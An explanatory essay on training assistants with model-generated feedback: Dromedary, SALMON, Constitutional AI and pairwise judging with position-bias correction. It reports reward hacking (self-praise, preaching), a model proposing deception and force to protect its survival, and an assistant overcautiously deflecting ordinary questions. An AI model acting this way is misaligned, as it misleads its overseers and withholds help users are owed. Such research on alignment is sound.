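The prompt for answering these requests begins with 16 numbered principles, most of them one sentence long. They tell the assistant to discourage harmful activities, admit what it doesn't know, reason step by step and present both sides of controversies, among other things. Five demonstrations follow. Between the request and the answer, each has a passage of "internal thoughts" that picks out the relevant rules. One of them goes as follows:

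1. **Request.** The user asks who is president of the US in 2025.
2. **Rules.** The question concerns 2025, but the assistant's knowledge ends in 2021. Rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge) therefore apply.
3. **Answer.** The assistant explains that it can't predict the president in 2025. It names Joe Biden as president in 2021 and advises the user to check a current source.

A new request goes at the end of the prompt, and LLaMA writes both the thoughts and the answer. LLaMA also chooses which rules apply, without a separate program. Once it has written "candor", it is more likely to admit that it doesn't know the answer.

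The answer in this demonstration opens with "As an AI language model", and its cut-off date is September 2021. Both were typical of ChatGPT at the time, so the style seems to come from an existing assistant, as it did with URIAL.

The rules and demonstrations filled about 1,800 tokens, and the researchers limited each response to 256 tokens. After they dropped low-quality responses, 258,878 pairs of requests and responses remained, covering about 71% of the requests.

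### Training without the rules

Sun and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA-65B on the requests and final answers, without the rules, demonstrations or thoughts. They call this "principle engraving" and report that the fine-tuned model did better on alignment benchmarks than LLaMA with the full prompt.

It also gave answers that were too short, and it sometimes recited Wikipedia passages without addressing the question. The short demonstrations and the 256-token limit probably contributed to the short answers. To lengthen them, the researchers wrote a prompt describing an "extensive" version of Dromedary that gives long, detailed answers. The fine-tuned model answered the requests again with this prompt and a 512-token limit. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of LLaMA-65B on the 358,777 new responses. This is a form of context distillation that uses sampled text instead of stored probabilities.

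The researchers say humans contributed fewer than 300 lines: 195 seed prompts (the 175 from Self-Instruct and one for each question type), 16 principles and five demonstrations. That count can't include the 910 question-and-answer pairs they adapted from Vicuna, a chatbot trained on ChatGPT conversations. LLaMA did not write these pairs, so Dromedary is strictly speaking a mixed pipeline. But the pairs made up less than 0.4% of the data in the training run that used them, and served only to teach the model its own identity.

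### What the rules improved

The main results are below, on TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions and on Anthropic's HHH comparisons.

| Model | TruthfulQA: true | TruthfulQA: true and informative | HHH comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 57% | 53% | 77% |
| Alpaca-65B (reproduction) | 47% | 47% | 79% |
| Dromedary, short answers | 74% | 57% | 85% |
| Dromedary, final | 72% | 61% | 83% |
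| Vicuna 13B | 84% | 84% | not reported |
| ChatGPT | not reported | not reported | 87% |

Most of the gain on the HHH comparisons came from harmlessness, where accuracy rose from 71% to 91%. Accuracy on honesty rose only from 72% to 74%. On TruthfulQA, the version with short answers was far more truthful than LLaMA, but partly because more of its answers were true but uninformative (17%, compared with 4% for LLaMA).

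Longer answers were more informative but slightly lowered the HHH score, a loss that Sun and colleagues call a "verbose tax". They also report that Dromedary scored 69% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, beating GPT-4. That comparison is shaky because they scored Dromedary by a modified method and took GPT-4's result from OpenAI.

GPT-4 also compared Dromedary's answers with those of other chatbots on the questions used to test Vicuna, with no human raters. Dromedary beat Alpaca and text-davinci-003 but lost to ChatGPT and Vicuna. Its prompt for this test included two example conversations, so it still used few-shot prompting.

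### Failures on the demonstrated cases

Sun and colleagues show two failures of the final model. When asked about today's weather in New York, it described the city's population and area. When asked to identify Zhiqing Sun, the paper's first author, it invented a professor born in 1966.

The training prompt's five demonstrations had covered both cases. In one, a user asks about the weather, and the assistant explains that it has no live data. In another, a user asks who Zhiqing Sun is, and the assistant admits that it doesn't know. Both failed answers instead resemble the answer in the fifth demonstration, about alpacas, and begin with nearly the same words. That answer follows rule 8, under which the assistant recites facts from Wikipedia about a known subject. LLaMA often applied rule 8 to the topic-based requests, so the fine-tuned model may have learned to recite facts whenever a request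 contains a name.

One sample answer fails more subtly. When asked for a program that counts how often a specific word occurs in a file, Dromedary wrote one that counts the word "specific".

The pipeline never checks a finished answer against the rules the model chose for it. Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reflect* that instruction-tuned models are better at spotting violations in a finished response than at avoiding them while writing. Such a check might therefore have helped, if a base model can do it.

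It is also unclear how much the 16 principles contributed. Sun and colleagues left testing Dromedary without some of them to future work. Zhao and colleagues found no clear difference when they removed the rules from URIAL's prompt, so most of the effect of Dromedary's prompt may have come from its five demonstrations.

### SALMON: a preference model that reads principles

Dromedary learned only from demonstrations. Later in 2023, Sun, Shen and colleagues added reinforcement learning in *SALMON* and built Dromedary-2 on the base model Llama 2 70B. They report using six demonstrations and 31 principles, 17 for writing responses and 14 for reinforcement learning.

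The supervised stage became simpler. The sixth demonstration shows a long answer with an overview, details and a summary, which made the separate lengthening stage unnecessary. The researchers also replaced the requests written by the model with about 150,000 from public collections, including 90,000 from people's conversations with ChatGPT, and kept only the user's first message.

To produce preference data, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each of about 9,800 requests, then judged which was better by one principle at a time from a list of ten. An ordinary preference model would learn a single fixed standard from such labels and score a response $y$ to a request $x$ as $r(x,y)$. SALMON's preference model also takes a list of principles $c$ as input and computes $r(x,y,c)$, so the same response can score high under one list and low under another.

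To make the preference model pay attention to the list, the researchers wrote a negative version of each principle. Each training example has a random selection of principles, some of them negated, and the principle with the largest difference between the two responses decides the label. In their own example, the scores are:

| Principle | Response A | Response B | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 2 | 1 | A by 1 |
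| Ethical, negated | 3 | 5 | A by 2 |
| Specific | 6 | 5 | A by 1 |

Response B is more ethical, but the principle is negated, so this difference favors A. It is the largest difference, so the label is A. If "Ethical" had not been negated, the label would have been B.

During reinforcement learning, the preference model scored each response by three principles, drawn at random for each request from the list of 14.

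### Stopping reward hacking with a sentence

In reward hacking, a model raises its score without giving better answers. In early runs, Dromedary-2 learned to offer general advice instead of a solution, to praise its own response, and to add unrequested lessons, such as a second worked example after a math problem. Developers using RLHF usually address reward hacking by collecting new human comparisons of the model's latest outputs. Sun and colleagues instead wrote a new principle against each behavior and gave it to the same preference model. Under one of these principles, the assistant should not comment on its own response.

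They tested this on human-labeled pairs from Anthropic, adding a few sentences of self-praise, apparently to the worse response in each pair. The preference model chose correctly in only 17.3% of cases with ordinary helpfulness principles and in 89.8% with the new ones. Accuracy on the unaltered pairs fell only from 72.1% to 69.8%. The repair is simple and effective, but someone has to notice the trick before they can write principles against it.

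The judge did not always score the more helpful response higher, so the researchers supplemented the principles with a bonus for length, worth up to 5 points on general questions, and another for answering in the user's language. On reasoning problems, they penalised length instead.

### Scores

| Model | MT-Bench, first answer | MT-Bench, follow-up | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning | 7.48 | 6.34 | not reported |
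| Dromedary-2 | 7.77 | 6.96 | 88.3% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 7.04 | 6.73 | 92.7% |

AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those of text-davinci-003. Dromedary-2 beat Meta's own chat model on one test and lost to it on the other, although Meta had used more than a million human preferences.

Before reinforcement learning, Dromedary-2 scored higher than the chat model on first answers but lower on follow-ups. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for Llama 2 70B using only URIAL's prompt. After reinforcement learning, Dromedary-2 scored higher on both. Some of this gain may come from the length bonus, since GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. The share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA also rose from 89% to 98%, but the model still invented facts and made reasoning errors.

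### Which parts came from the base model

| Part | Dromedary | Dromedary-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | LLaMA-65B, from 195 human seeds | Public collections |
| Responses for fine-tuning | LLaMA-65B and its fine-tuned version, plus 910 adapted pairs | Llama 2 70B, with six demonstrations |
| Preference labels | None | The fine-tuned model, plus 320,000 outside preferences |
| Other rewards | None | Bonuses for length and language |

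Sun and colleagues first trained Dromedary-2's preference model on 160,000 human preferences from Anthropic and 160,000 from a Stanford dataset based on Reddit votes, although they list Dromedary-2 as using no preference annotations. Because SALMON relies partly on these outside human preferences, its scores don't show that a base model can replace human judgment.

Their own tests give an idea of how much the human labels mattered. These are accuracies on Anthropic's held-out pairs, where guessing would give 50%:

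| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model after outside preferences only | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| Final preference model, helpfulness principles | 72.1% | 64.1% |
| Final preference model, safety principles | 59.2% | 71.2% |
| Fine-tuned model, asked which is more harmless | 67.2% | 54.3% |

The model's own labels made the preference model steerable but hardly raised its best accuracy. The test favours the preference models, because they had trained on other pairs from the same Anthropic collection. Still, the fine-tuned model, which had no human preference data, did little better than chance when asked directly which response was more harmless.

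## Constitutional AI in 2022: what the pretrained model did and what it did not

A year before SALMON, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to judge harmlessness, with a constitution in place of human labels for harm. The researchers, at Anthropic, kept human labels for helpfulness, and these influenced nearly every step of the pipeline.

Many summaries miss this, partly because the paper's abstract says that the only human oversight comes from a list of rules. That is true for harmlessness but not for the assistant as a whole. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), the web page announcing the paper, repeats the abstract's sentence. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still says that human feedback enters only through the principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the judge as an AI trained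 to follow the constitution, although the judge was usually a base model that read one principle in its prompt. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes the models correctly.

The pipeline used these models:

| Step | Model | Human helpfulness labels behind it? |
|---|---|---|
| Write extra harmful prompts | Base model | No |
| Answer, critique and revise | Helpful-only model | Yes |
| Answer ordinary requests | Helpful-only model | Yes |
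| Learn from these responses | Base model, which becomes SL-CAI | Yes, through the responses |
| Write pairs of responses | SL-CAI | Yes, through the responses |
| Judge which is less harmful | Base model | No |
| Judge with written reasoning (a variant) | Helpful-only model | Yes |
| Score responses during reinforcement learning | Preference model | Yes, 135,296 comparisons |

The helpful-only model is a base model trained with RLHF on human comparisons for helpfulness alone. It follows instructions well, including harmful ones. Anthropic had previously started RLHF from a model with the HHH prompt distilled into it. Bai and colleagues dropped that step because distillation made little difference compared with reinforcement learning.

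### Critiques and revisions

The supervised stage begins with red-team prompts, which are attempts to provoke a harmful response. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them in conversation with Anthropic's models, and a base model with a few-shot prompt wrote another 140,335. Each prompt then goes through the following steps:

1. **Response.** The helpful-only model answers the prompt, often harmfully.
2. **Critique.** The software adds an instruction to identify what is harmful about the response, and the same model writes a critique.
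3. **Revision.** A second instruction asks the model to rewrite the response without the harmful content.
4. **Repetition.** The revision replaces the original response, and the critique and revision start again under another principle. Each prompt gets four rounds.

A principle at this stage is a pair of instructions, one for the critique and one for the revision. The researchers wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each round of critique and revision. Many are general and nearly alike, but one concerns whether the response suits young children, and another whether it sounds like a sensitive friend or therapist.

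In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The helpful-only model's first response recommends taking small items at busy times. The first critique is that this is advice on committing a crime, and the first revision advises against theft and suggests food banks. The later rounds add little. The second critique describes the response as perfect. The third is that the response should mention that theft is illegal, which it already does. The fourth is that talk of illegality is too intense for young children, so the last revision no longer mentions the law. The random draw of principles probably explains that change, since nothing in the request suggests a child.

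Even the helpful-only model sometimes wrote a critique where a revision belonged, or the reverse. Bai and colleagues therefore put five worked examples in the prompt, all in the same format. In two of them, the response is already good and the revision repeats it word for word, which shows the model that a response doesn't always need changing. The fifth concerns an overconfident answer about Mercury's orbit rather than a harmful one. The examples also contain errors, such as a statement in the first critique that arson should be "condoned".

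The researchers scored the revisions with preference models trained on human labels. Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The researchers also read samples and found that the first revision removed most of the harm. They warned that the scores become less reliable at high values, so the gains from the third and fourth revisions may be smaller than they look.

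The researchers also tested two simplifications. The first was to skip the critique and ask for a revision directly. This made the revisions less harmless for small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones, perhaps because many of the critiques were inaccurate or overstated. The researchers kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning more transparent. The second simplification was to use fewer principles, which did not change the harmlessness scores. Using more principles made the revisions more varied, which helps in the next stage because reinforcement learning can only reward responses that the model sometimes produces.

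Bai and colleagues then fine-tuned a base model, not the helpful-only one, on the revisions from all four rounds. Starting from a base model presumably avoided having to undo the helpful-only model's tendency to comply with harmful requests. *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, a summary on the site of the education company DeepLearning.AI, misidentifies the starting model, which is an easy mistake to make given the abstract's phrase "finetune the original model".

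The base model did not learn to be helpful by itself. Every response in the training set came from a model that had already learned from human preferences. About 731,000 were revised responses to attempts at provoking harm, four for each of 182,831 prompts. About 271,000 more were the helpful-only model's responses to ordinary requests, two for each of 135,296 requests.

The resulting model, SL-CAI, was more helpful and less harmful than the base model. It was also less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than Anthropic's earlier assistant, which had been trained with RLHF to be both helpful and harmless.

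### A multiple-choice question for the base model

Before using a model's labels for training, Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could recognise the better of two responses. They used the 221 comparisons that Askell and colleagues had written and added 217 harder ones, including some in which the worse response is harmless but evasive. At 52 billion parameters, the largest size tested, a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels still did better than the language model. The gap narrowed considerably when large models wrote out their reasoning before choosing, and the trend suggested that still larger models would close it.

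For the preference data, SL-CAI wrote two responses to each red-team prompt. The judge, which the paper calls the feedback model, then received a text with these parts:

1. a few worked examples of the same task, each with its own randomly drawn principle;
2. an instruction to consider a conversation between a human and an assistant, followed by the conversation;
3. one principle for choosing between the responses;
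4. the two responses, labelled (A) and (B);
5. the words "The answer is:".

This format suits a base model because the most likely continuation is one of the two labels, so the judge doesn't have to follow an instruction or write a sentence. This stage also has 16 principles, different from the first set. One is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely give, and another mentions Martin Luther King Jr. and Mahatma Gandhi as role models.

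The software reads the probabilities of the two labels from the judge instead of sampling an answer. If the judge gives "(A)" probability $p_A$ and "(B)" probability $p_B$, the soft label is

$$q = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

Suppose $p_A$ is 0.30 and $p_B$ is 0.10, with the other 0.60 spread over continuations that don't answer the question. The soft label for A is then 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. Soft labels led to much better results than hard ones, which record only the winner. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that a response labelled 0.75 is the better one about three times in four. Calibration doesn't rule out order bias, a tendency to favour one letter or position.

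The preference model learns from the soft label through a small change to the loss for preference pairs. If $d$ is the score of A minus the score of B, the loss is

$$L = -q\,\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\,\log\sigma(-d)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(d) = q$, or $d = \log\frac{q}{1-q}$. For a single pair, a soft label therefore sets a finite target for the difference in scores (1.10 for a label of 0.75), while a hard label does not.

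Each red-team prompt produced one comparison under one principle, 182,831 in total. The preference model doesn't take the principle as input, unlike the one in SALMON. It learns a single standard that blends all 16 principles, and Bai and colleagues found that it behaved more robustly than one trained with the same principle for every label.

They then added the 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so the preference model was a hybrid. Reinforcement learning started from SL-CAI and used the earlier prompts plus 965,442 new model-written prompts, about half of them for red-teaming. The researchers call the result RL-CAI.

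### Written reasoning and clamped labels

In a variant of the judging step, the judge writes out its reasoning before it chooses, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Bai and colleagues used the helpful-only model as the judge here because it wrote better reasoning than the base model. The prompt contains an instruction to think step by step and six examples with handwritten reasoning. In one example, both responses explain how to administer a date-rape drug, and the reasoning ends with a choice of the response that at least mentions that this is illegal.

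The model's reasoning usually ends by naming the better option. Once "option (B)" is in the text, the model is almost certain to answer (B), so the labels come out near 0 or 1 even when the decision was close. Sampling several chains of reasoning for each pair and averaging the labels would restore some of the lost uncertainty, but would take several times as much compute. The researchers instead clamped the labels, raising any probability below 0.4 to 0.4 and lowering any above 0.6 to 0.6. Clamping between 0.2 and 0.8 had helped slightly, and the narrower range helped more. Without clamping, the final model learned to give more extreme responses.

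The formulas suggest why. In the idealised objective for reinforcement learning, a score difference of $d$ multiplies the model's odds of giving A instead of B by $e^{d/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. With $\beta = 0.5$, the effect is as follows:

| Label for A | Target score difference | Odds of A over B multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 2.25 |
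| 0.80 | 1.39 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 9,801 |

Clamping keeps the direction of each verdict but makes the reward for following it much smaller. It also discards real confidence, because an obvious case and a borderline one both end up at 0.6.

### What the crowdworkers preferred

Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between two responses at each turn. Bai and colleagues collected 10,274 such comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 versions of the models. They used these to compute Elo scores, which come from chess and are meaningful only relative to each other. A model that leads another by $D$ points should win a share $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$ of their comparisons, which is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale.

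The paper shows the scores only as plots. *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models* gives approximate values:

| Model | Source of harmlessness labels | Harmlessness Elo | Helpfulness Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Model | 120 | 110 |
| RLHF, helpful and harmless | People | 0 | 100 |
| RLHF, helpful only | None | −50 | 145 |

By the formula, crowdworkers would prefer the constitutional model to the one trained with human harmlessness labels about 67% of the time for harmlessness and 51% for helpfulness. They would prefer it to the helpful-only model 73% of the time for harmlessness and 45% for helpfulness. RL-CAI seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful with written reasoning than without it.

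The comparison with human labels is not quite fair. Those labels came from crowdworkers who simply chose the more harmless response, which was often a canned refusal. For the new test, crowdworkers were instructed to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. The older model had therefore learned to be evasive in a way the new test penalised, and its harmlessness score fell late in training.

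A second measure did not penalise evasion in this way. Bai and colleagues trained a model on crowdworkers' ratings of how harmful a conversation was, from 0 to 4, and used it to score 256 responses to each of 64 red-team prompts. On this measure, the constitutional models and the model trained on human harm labels became steadily less harmful during training, while the helpful-only model became more harmful. The method therefore probably made the assistant less evasive at a similar level of safety, rather than much safer.

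The samples show the difference in manner. InstructGPT had invented theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The older Anthropic model replied to the same question that it did not understand, while RL-CAI treated it as a joke and advised against eating socks. Both Anthropic models gave sensible answers about plastic straws, so the older one was not evasive about everything.

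### Preaching and boilerplate

With too much reinforcement learning, RL-CAI became harsh towards users who sent harmful prompts, or added the same comforting phrases to most of its responses. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, it correctly said no, then assured the user that they were valued as they were. This was another case of reward hacking, presumably because the preference model had learned to treat condemnation and warmth as signs of a harmless response, so the assistant overused both.

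One remedy was to rewrite some of the principles for judging, for example by including an instruction to avoid responses that are "too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive". Bai and colleagues judged the rewritten principles by reading samples, so it is uncertain how much the changes helped. SALMON later used the same kind of repair, with the same weakness. Bai and colleagues also credit the mixture of principles and the soft or clamped labels with better responses.

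### One general principle or many specific ones

The original constitution's sixteen principles about harm did not cover everything that might go wrong, and they hardly affected answers about self-preservation. In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic researchers asked the helpful-only model how it would protect something essential to its survival, and it proposed secrecy, deception and, if necessary, force. RL-CAI, which was trained with that constitution, also suggested hiding the thing and building up its own power.

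Kundu and colleagues compared two ways to discourage five traits in a model: stating a desire for power, for self-preservation, or for self-replication; seeking risk; and insisting on having an identity. In the first, they wrote four specific principles for each trait. In the second, they asked only which response is better for humanity, and phrased this question in nine ways, for example by asking which response someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

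The judge was again a base model, now with 175 billion parameters. In the cleanest comparison, two preference models were trained on the same questions and responses, but one used labels based on specific principles and the other used labels based on a general one. On test questions about nine related traits, the specific principles worked somewhat better overall, though the general one nearly matched them on some traits. The general principle did worst on whether an AI insists on having an identity, which has no obvious bearing on the good of humanity. On those questions, its preference model favoured the harmless answer only about 60% of the time.

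A preference model trained with the general principle on a broader set of questions also learned to recognise ordinary harm. On 500 comparisons where four crowdworkers had agreed, it did better than a preference model of the same size trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. For detecting the traits, however, the general principle worked well only when the preference model had 175 billion parameters, and performance rose sharply between 52 billion and that size. This suggests that the method may work poorly on a small open model.

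Preference models learned more from pairs of responses written by a 6.4-billion-parameter model than from pairs written by models with 22 or 175 billion parameters. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the small model's responses differed more in meaning, while the larger models' differed mainly in wording, so the judge had to choose on superficial grounds. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes token choice more random, barely helped.

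Crowdworkers found the assistant less and less helpful as it trained without human helpfulness labels. The researchers had run reinforcement learning with a preference model trained only on the judge's answers about the good of humanity. After about 250 steps, the assistant began to deflect. When asked to choose between immortality and limitless power, it had at first picked immortality, but now it said that it was a digital assistant and could not answer such questions. The researchers prevented this by also training the preference model on 97,706 human comparisons for helpfulness. The resulting assistant was about as helpful as a standard constitutional model and nearly as harmless.

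The shorter and more general a constitution is, the more its effect depends on how the base model interprets it. Kundu and colleagues call this a potentially huge problem, because the judge model's interpretation of what is good for humanity comes from its pretraining data in some complicated way and depends on culture, language and era.

*C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that a short constitution can work. A constitution of 15 principles, selected from 58 by a statistical method that removes redundant ones, kept safety scores high without loss in reasoning or mathematics. This fits the earlier finding that adding principles did not make revisions more harmless. The study also had Llama-3-8B choose between responses under each of 185 principles. Its choices matched human preferences better when the principles were worded positively, such as "most reliable", than when they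 were worded negatively, such as "least unreliable". After fine-tuning on a constitution, though, models followed the negative principles better than the positive ones.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of principles for its chatbot Claude with a document that sets out general principles and explains why Claude should behave in certain ways (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*). Anthropic argues that models apply specific rules badly in situations nobody foresaw, but it keeps a few absolute rules for the gravest cases, such as help with biological weapons. The evidence that giving reasons helps is mixed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) found little difference between rules with and without reasons once later training rewarded breaking the rules.

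### What a strict version must replace

The judge needs the least change because, in the version without written reasoning, it is already a base model with a few-shot prompt. The base model also wrote most of the red-team prompts. The human-written prompts could stay, but many are partial conversations that include replies from Anthropic's earlier assistants, so a strict version could keep only the user's opening message.

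The model that writes critiques and revisions is harder to replace with a base model. Even the helpful-only model needed worked examples to keep critiques and revisions apart, so a base model would need them to do the task at all. Skipping the critique would simplify the task, and large models' revisions were almost as good without it. But small models, which most need a simpler task, wrote worse revisions without critiques.

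The largest gap is that helpfulness still depended on human comparisons, which had shaped the model that wrote the first responses, the 271,000 helpful answers used for fine-tuning, and the preference model. URIAL and Dromedary later showed that a base model with a few-shot prompt can write helpful answers. But the preference model would still need something to balance harmlessness, or the assistant may become as evasive as the one Kundu and colleagues trained without human labels. Their result doesn't rule out using a base model's own judgments of helpfulness, because they asked their judge only what was good for humanity, not which response was more helpful. Bai and colleagues expected that a base model and extensive prompting would be enough to produce a helpful assistant, but they left this to future work.

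## How to ask a base model which of two answers is better

In a strict version of Constitutional AI, the base model has to judge helpfulness as well as harm, and the multiple-choice format from 2022 can be used for both. The quality of its judgments depends on details that are easy to get wrong, such as the order of the examples and which response comes first.

### The procedure, with one pair worked through

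A careful version has seven steps:

1. **Define "better".** The prompt opens with a sentence or two on the criterion, such as helpfulness or a principle from the constitution.
2. **Show worked examples.** Each has a request, two responses and the letter of the better one. Half the answers are A and half are B, in mixed order.
3. **Add the new pair and stop just before the answer.** The prompt ends with the words that precede the letter in every example, such as "Better response:".
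4. **Read two log-probabilities.** The software looks up the log-probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, converts them to probabilities and rescales these to sum to 1. If the two letters had little probability to begin with, the model has not picked up the format.
5. **Swap the two responses and repeat.** The examples stay as they were.
6. **Average.** Each response gets the mean of its probabilities from the two passes.
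7. **Drop or soften disagreements.** If the two passes favour different responses, the developer leaves the pair out or keeps it with a soft label.

The following numbers are invented. A judge compares responses X and Y:

| Pass | A is | B is | Probability of "A" | Probability of "B" | Rescaled, X | Rescaled, Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | Y | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Swapped | Y | X | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
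| Average | | | | | 0.375 | 0.625 |

A developer who ran only the first pass would record X as the winner. When the answers are swapped, Y wins, and Y also wins on the average of the two passes. The judge picked A both times, so it is biased towards the letter or the first position, but its preference for A was much stronger when A was Y.

The two passes also make it possible to separate the lean from the preference. Let $\ell_1$ be the log-odds of A over B in the first pass, $\log(p_A/p_B)$, and let $\ell_2$ be the same quantity after the swap. Suppose the log-odds are the sum of a constant lean $b$ towards A and a preference $d$ for X over Y. X is A in the first pass and B in the second, so

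$$\ell_1 = b + d, \qquad \ell_2 = b - d, \qquad d = \frac{\ell_1 - \ell_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2}{2}$$

In the example, $\ell_1$ is 0.20 and $\ell_2$ is 1.39, which gives $b = 0.79$ and $d = -0.59$. For two equally good responses, this judge would give A a probability of $\sigma(0.79) = 0.69$. Without this lean toward A, it would give X a probability of $\sigma(-0.59) = 0.36$, close to the plain average of 0.375.

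The plain average and the corrected value always give the same winner, but the strength of the preference can differ a lot. With $b = 3$ and $d = 1$, the judge picks A in both passes, and the plain average for X is only 0.55, while the corrected value is 0.73.

If the model judges each pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped, its two verdicts disagree whenever its bias toward one position is stronger than its preference between the answers. Dropping those pairs removes only near-ties if the bias is small, but if the bias is large, it also removes many pairs on which the model had a real preference.

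Dropping pairs the judge is uncertain about suits DPO, whose training data usually records only which answer won. *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026) describes a small example with responses from a version of Qwen3-0.6B. The experimenters paired responses of similar length, had a judge compare each pair twice, and kept the 307 of 382 pairs on which both comparisons agreed. For training a preference model, it makes more sense to keep the uncertain pairs and give them soft labels.

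### Where the lean comes from

The few-shot examples in the prompt can bias the model's judgment. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) studied GPT-3 and GPT-2 on few-shot classification, such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Reordering the same four example reviews changed the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4%. Accuracy often still varied widely with 16 examples or a larger model.

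They traced the instability to three biases. Majority-label bias is a tendency to repeat the most frequent answer in the prompt. Recency bias is a tendency to repeat answers near the end of the prompt, and it can outweigh majority-label bias. When the prompt contained three positive examples followed by one negative, the model labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. Common-token bias is a tendency to predict words that are frequent in the pretraining data. On a task with 14 equally common topics, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

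Having as many examples answered A as B deals with majority-label bias. Recency bias is harder to avoid, since some example has to come last. Swapping the two answers and judging them again helps, because the same examples precede both passes and tilt them towards the same letter, which stands for a different answer each time. Shuffling the examples for each new pair also keeps the tilt from always favouring one letter.

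Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed a correction that needs no labelled data. They put a meaningless input such as "N/A" where the review should be and read the model's probabilities. An unbiased model would give each label 50%, but with one prompt GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. If $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the probabilities for the empty input and $q_A$ and $q_B$ those for a real one, the corrected probability, rescaled to sum to 1, is

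$$q'_A = \frac{q_A/c_A}{q_A/c_A + q_B/c_B}$$

If GPT-3 gave a review a 0.60 probability of being positive, the correction would lower it to 0.48, and the review would be classified as negative. The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. To use it on a judge, a developer could replace both responses with "N/A". If the judge then gives A a probability of 0.69, correcting the first pass in the invented example gives X a probability of 0.35, nearly the same as the result from combining the two passes.

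The model's bias toward one answer may be different for a pair of "N/A" responses than for a real pair, because the two look nothing alike. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) describes a later method that uses random words from the task's own texts instead.

Answer letters also bias a model's choices when the prompt contains no examples. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models, including the base versions of LLaMA, Llama 2 and Falcon. On 1,000 four-option questions with the right answers spread evenly over the letters, LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D only 15.8%. Its accuracy on the MMLU test was 53.1%, rising to 68.2% when every right answer was A and falling to 41.2% when every right answer was D.

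The first option in a multiple-choice question is normally labeled A, so a model's bias could come from the letter or the position. Zheng and colleagues tested the two separately. GPT-3.5's bias barely changed when they shuffled the letters, so that the first option might be C, but it nearly disappeared when they removed the letters and had the model give the text of an option. They conclude that the letters are the main cause. In LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, however, a pronounced bias remained without letters, so position mattered as well.

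GPT-3.5 still favoured certain answer options when the letters were replaced with other symbols, when it was told to consider the options fairly, and when it reasoned step by step. Removing the letters usually lowered accuracy. Five worked examples could reduce the bias, but they could also change its direction. LLaMA-30B, for example, avoided C without examples and favoured it with them. The bias also differed between models of different sizes in the same family, so a developer has to measure it for the specific model and prompt they use.

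Zheng and colleagues' method, PriDe, treats the observed probability of a letter as the product of a lean towards that letter and a preference for its content. For two options, this is the calculation with $b$ and $d$ above. PriDe estimates the lean on a small share of the questions, such as 5%, by reordering the options, and divides it out of the probabilities for the rest. If a judge's lean is stable, only a few pairs would need two passes. But the lean can shift with the subject, so it is worth re-estimating when the kind of request changes.

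### Whether the example labels must be right

Someone has to decide which response is better in each worked example, unless a method such as Internal Coherence Maximization searches for labels that predict one another. A few wrong decisions may not matter much. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested six language models, from 774 million parameters up to the base version of GPT-3, on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Replacing the correct labels in the 16 examples given to the models with random ones generally lowered performance by 0 to 5 percentage points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

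Other features of the examples mattered more. When the models had to predict the label directly, replacing the real labels with random English words lowered scores by a further 5 to 16 points. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Min and colleagues conclude that examples mostly show a model which answers are possible, what the inputs look like and how the text is laid out. The model has already learned something about the task in pretraining.

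This finding is compatible with the instability Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found, because random labels are roughly balanced and don't create a majority of one label. For a judge, the number and order of the A and B answers may therefore matter more than whether each one is right.

This has limits. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter base model, lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong. The tasks were also fairly standard, such as detecting paraphrases or hate speech. Pretraining helps the model less with an unusual principle or a question about which response is *worse*, so correct examples may be the only clear indication of what the letter means.

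### Google's study of AI labels

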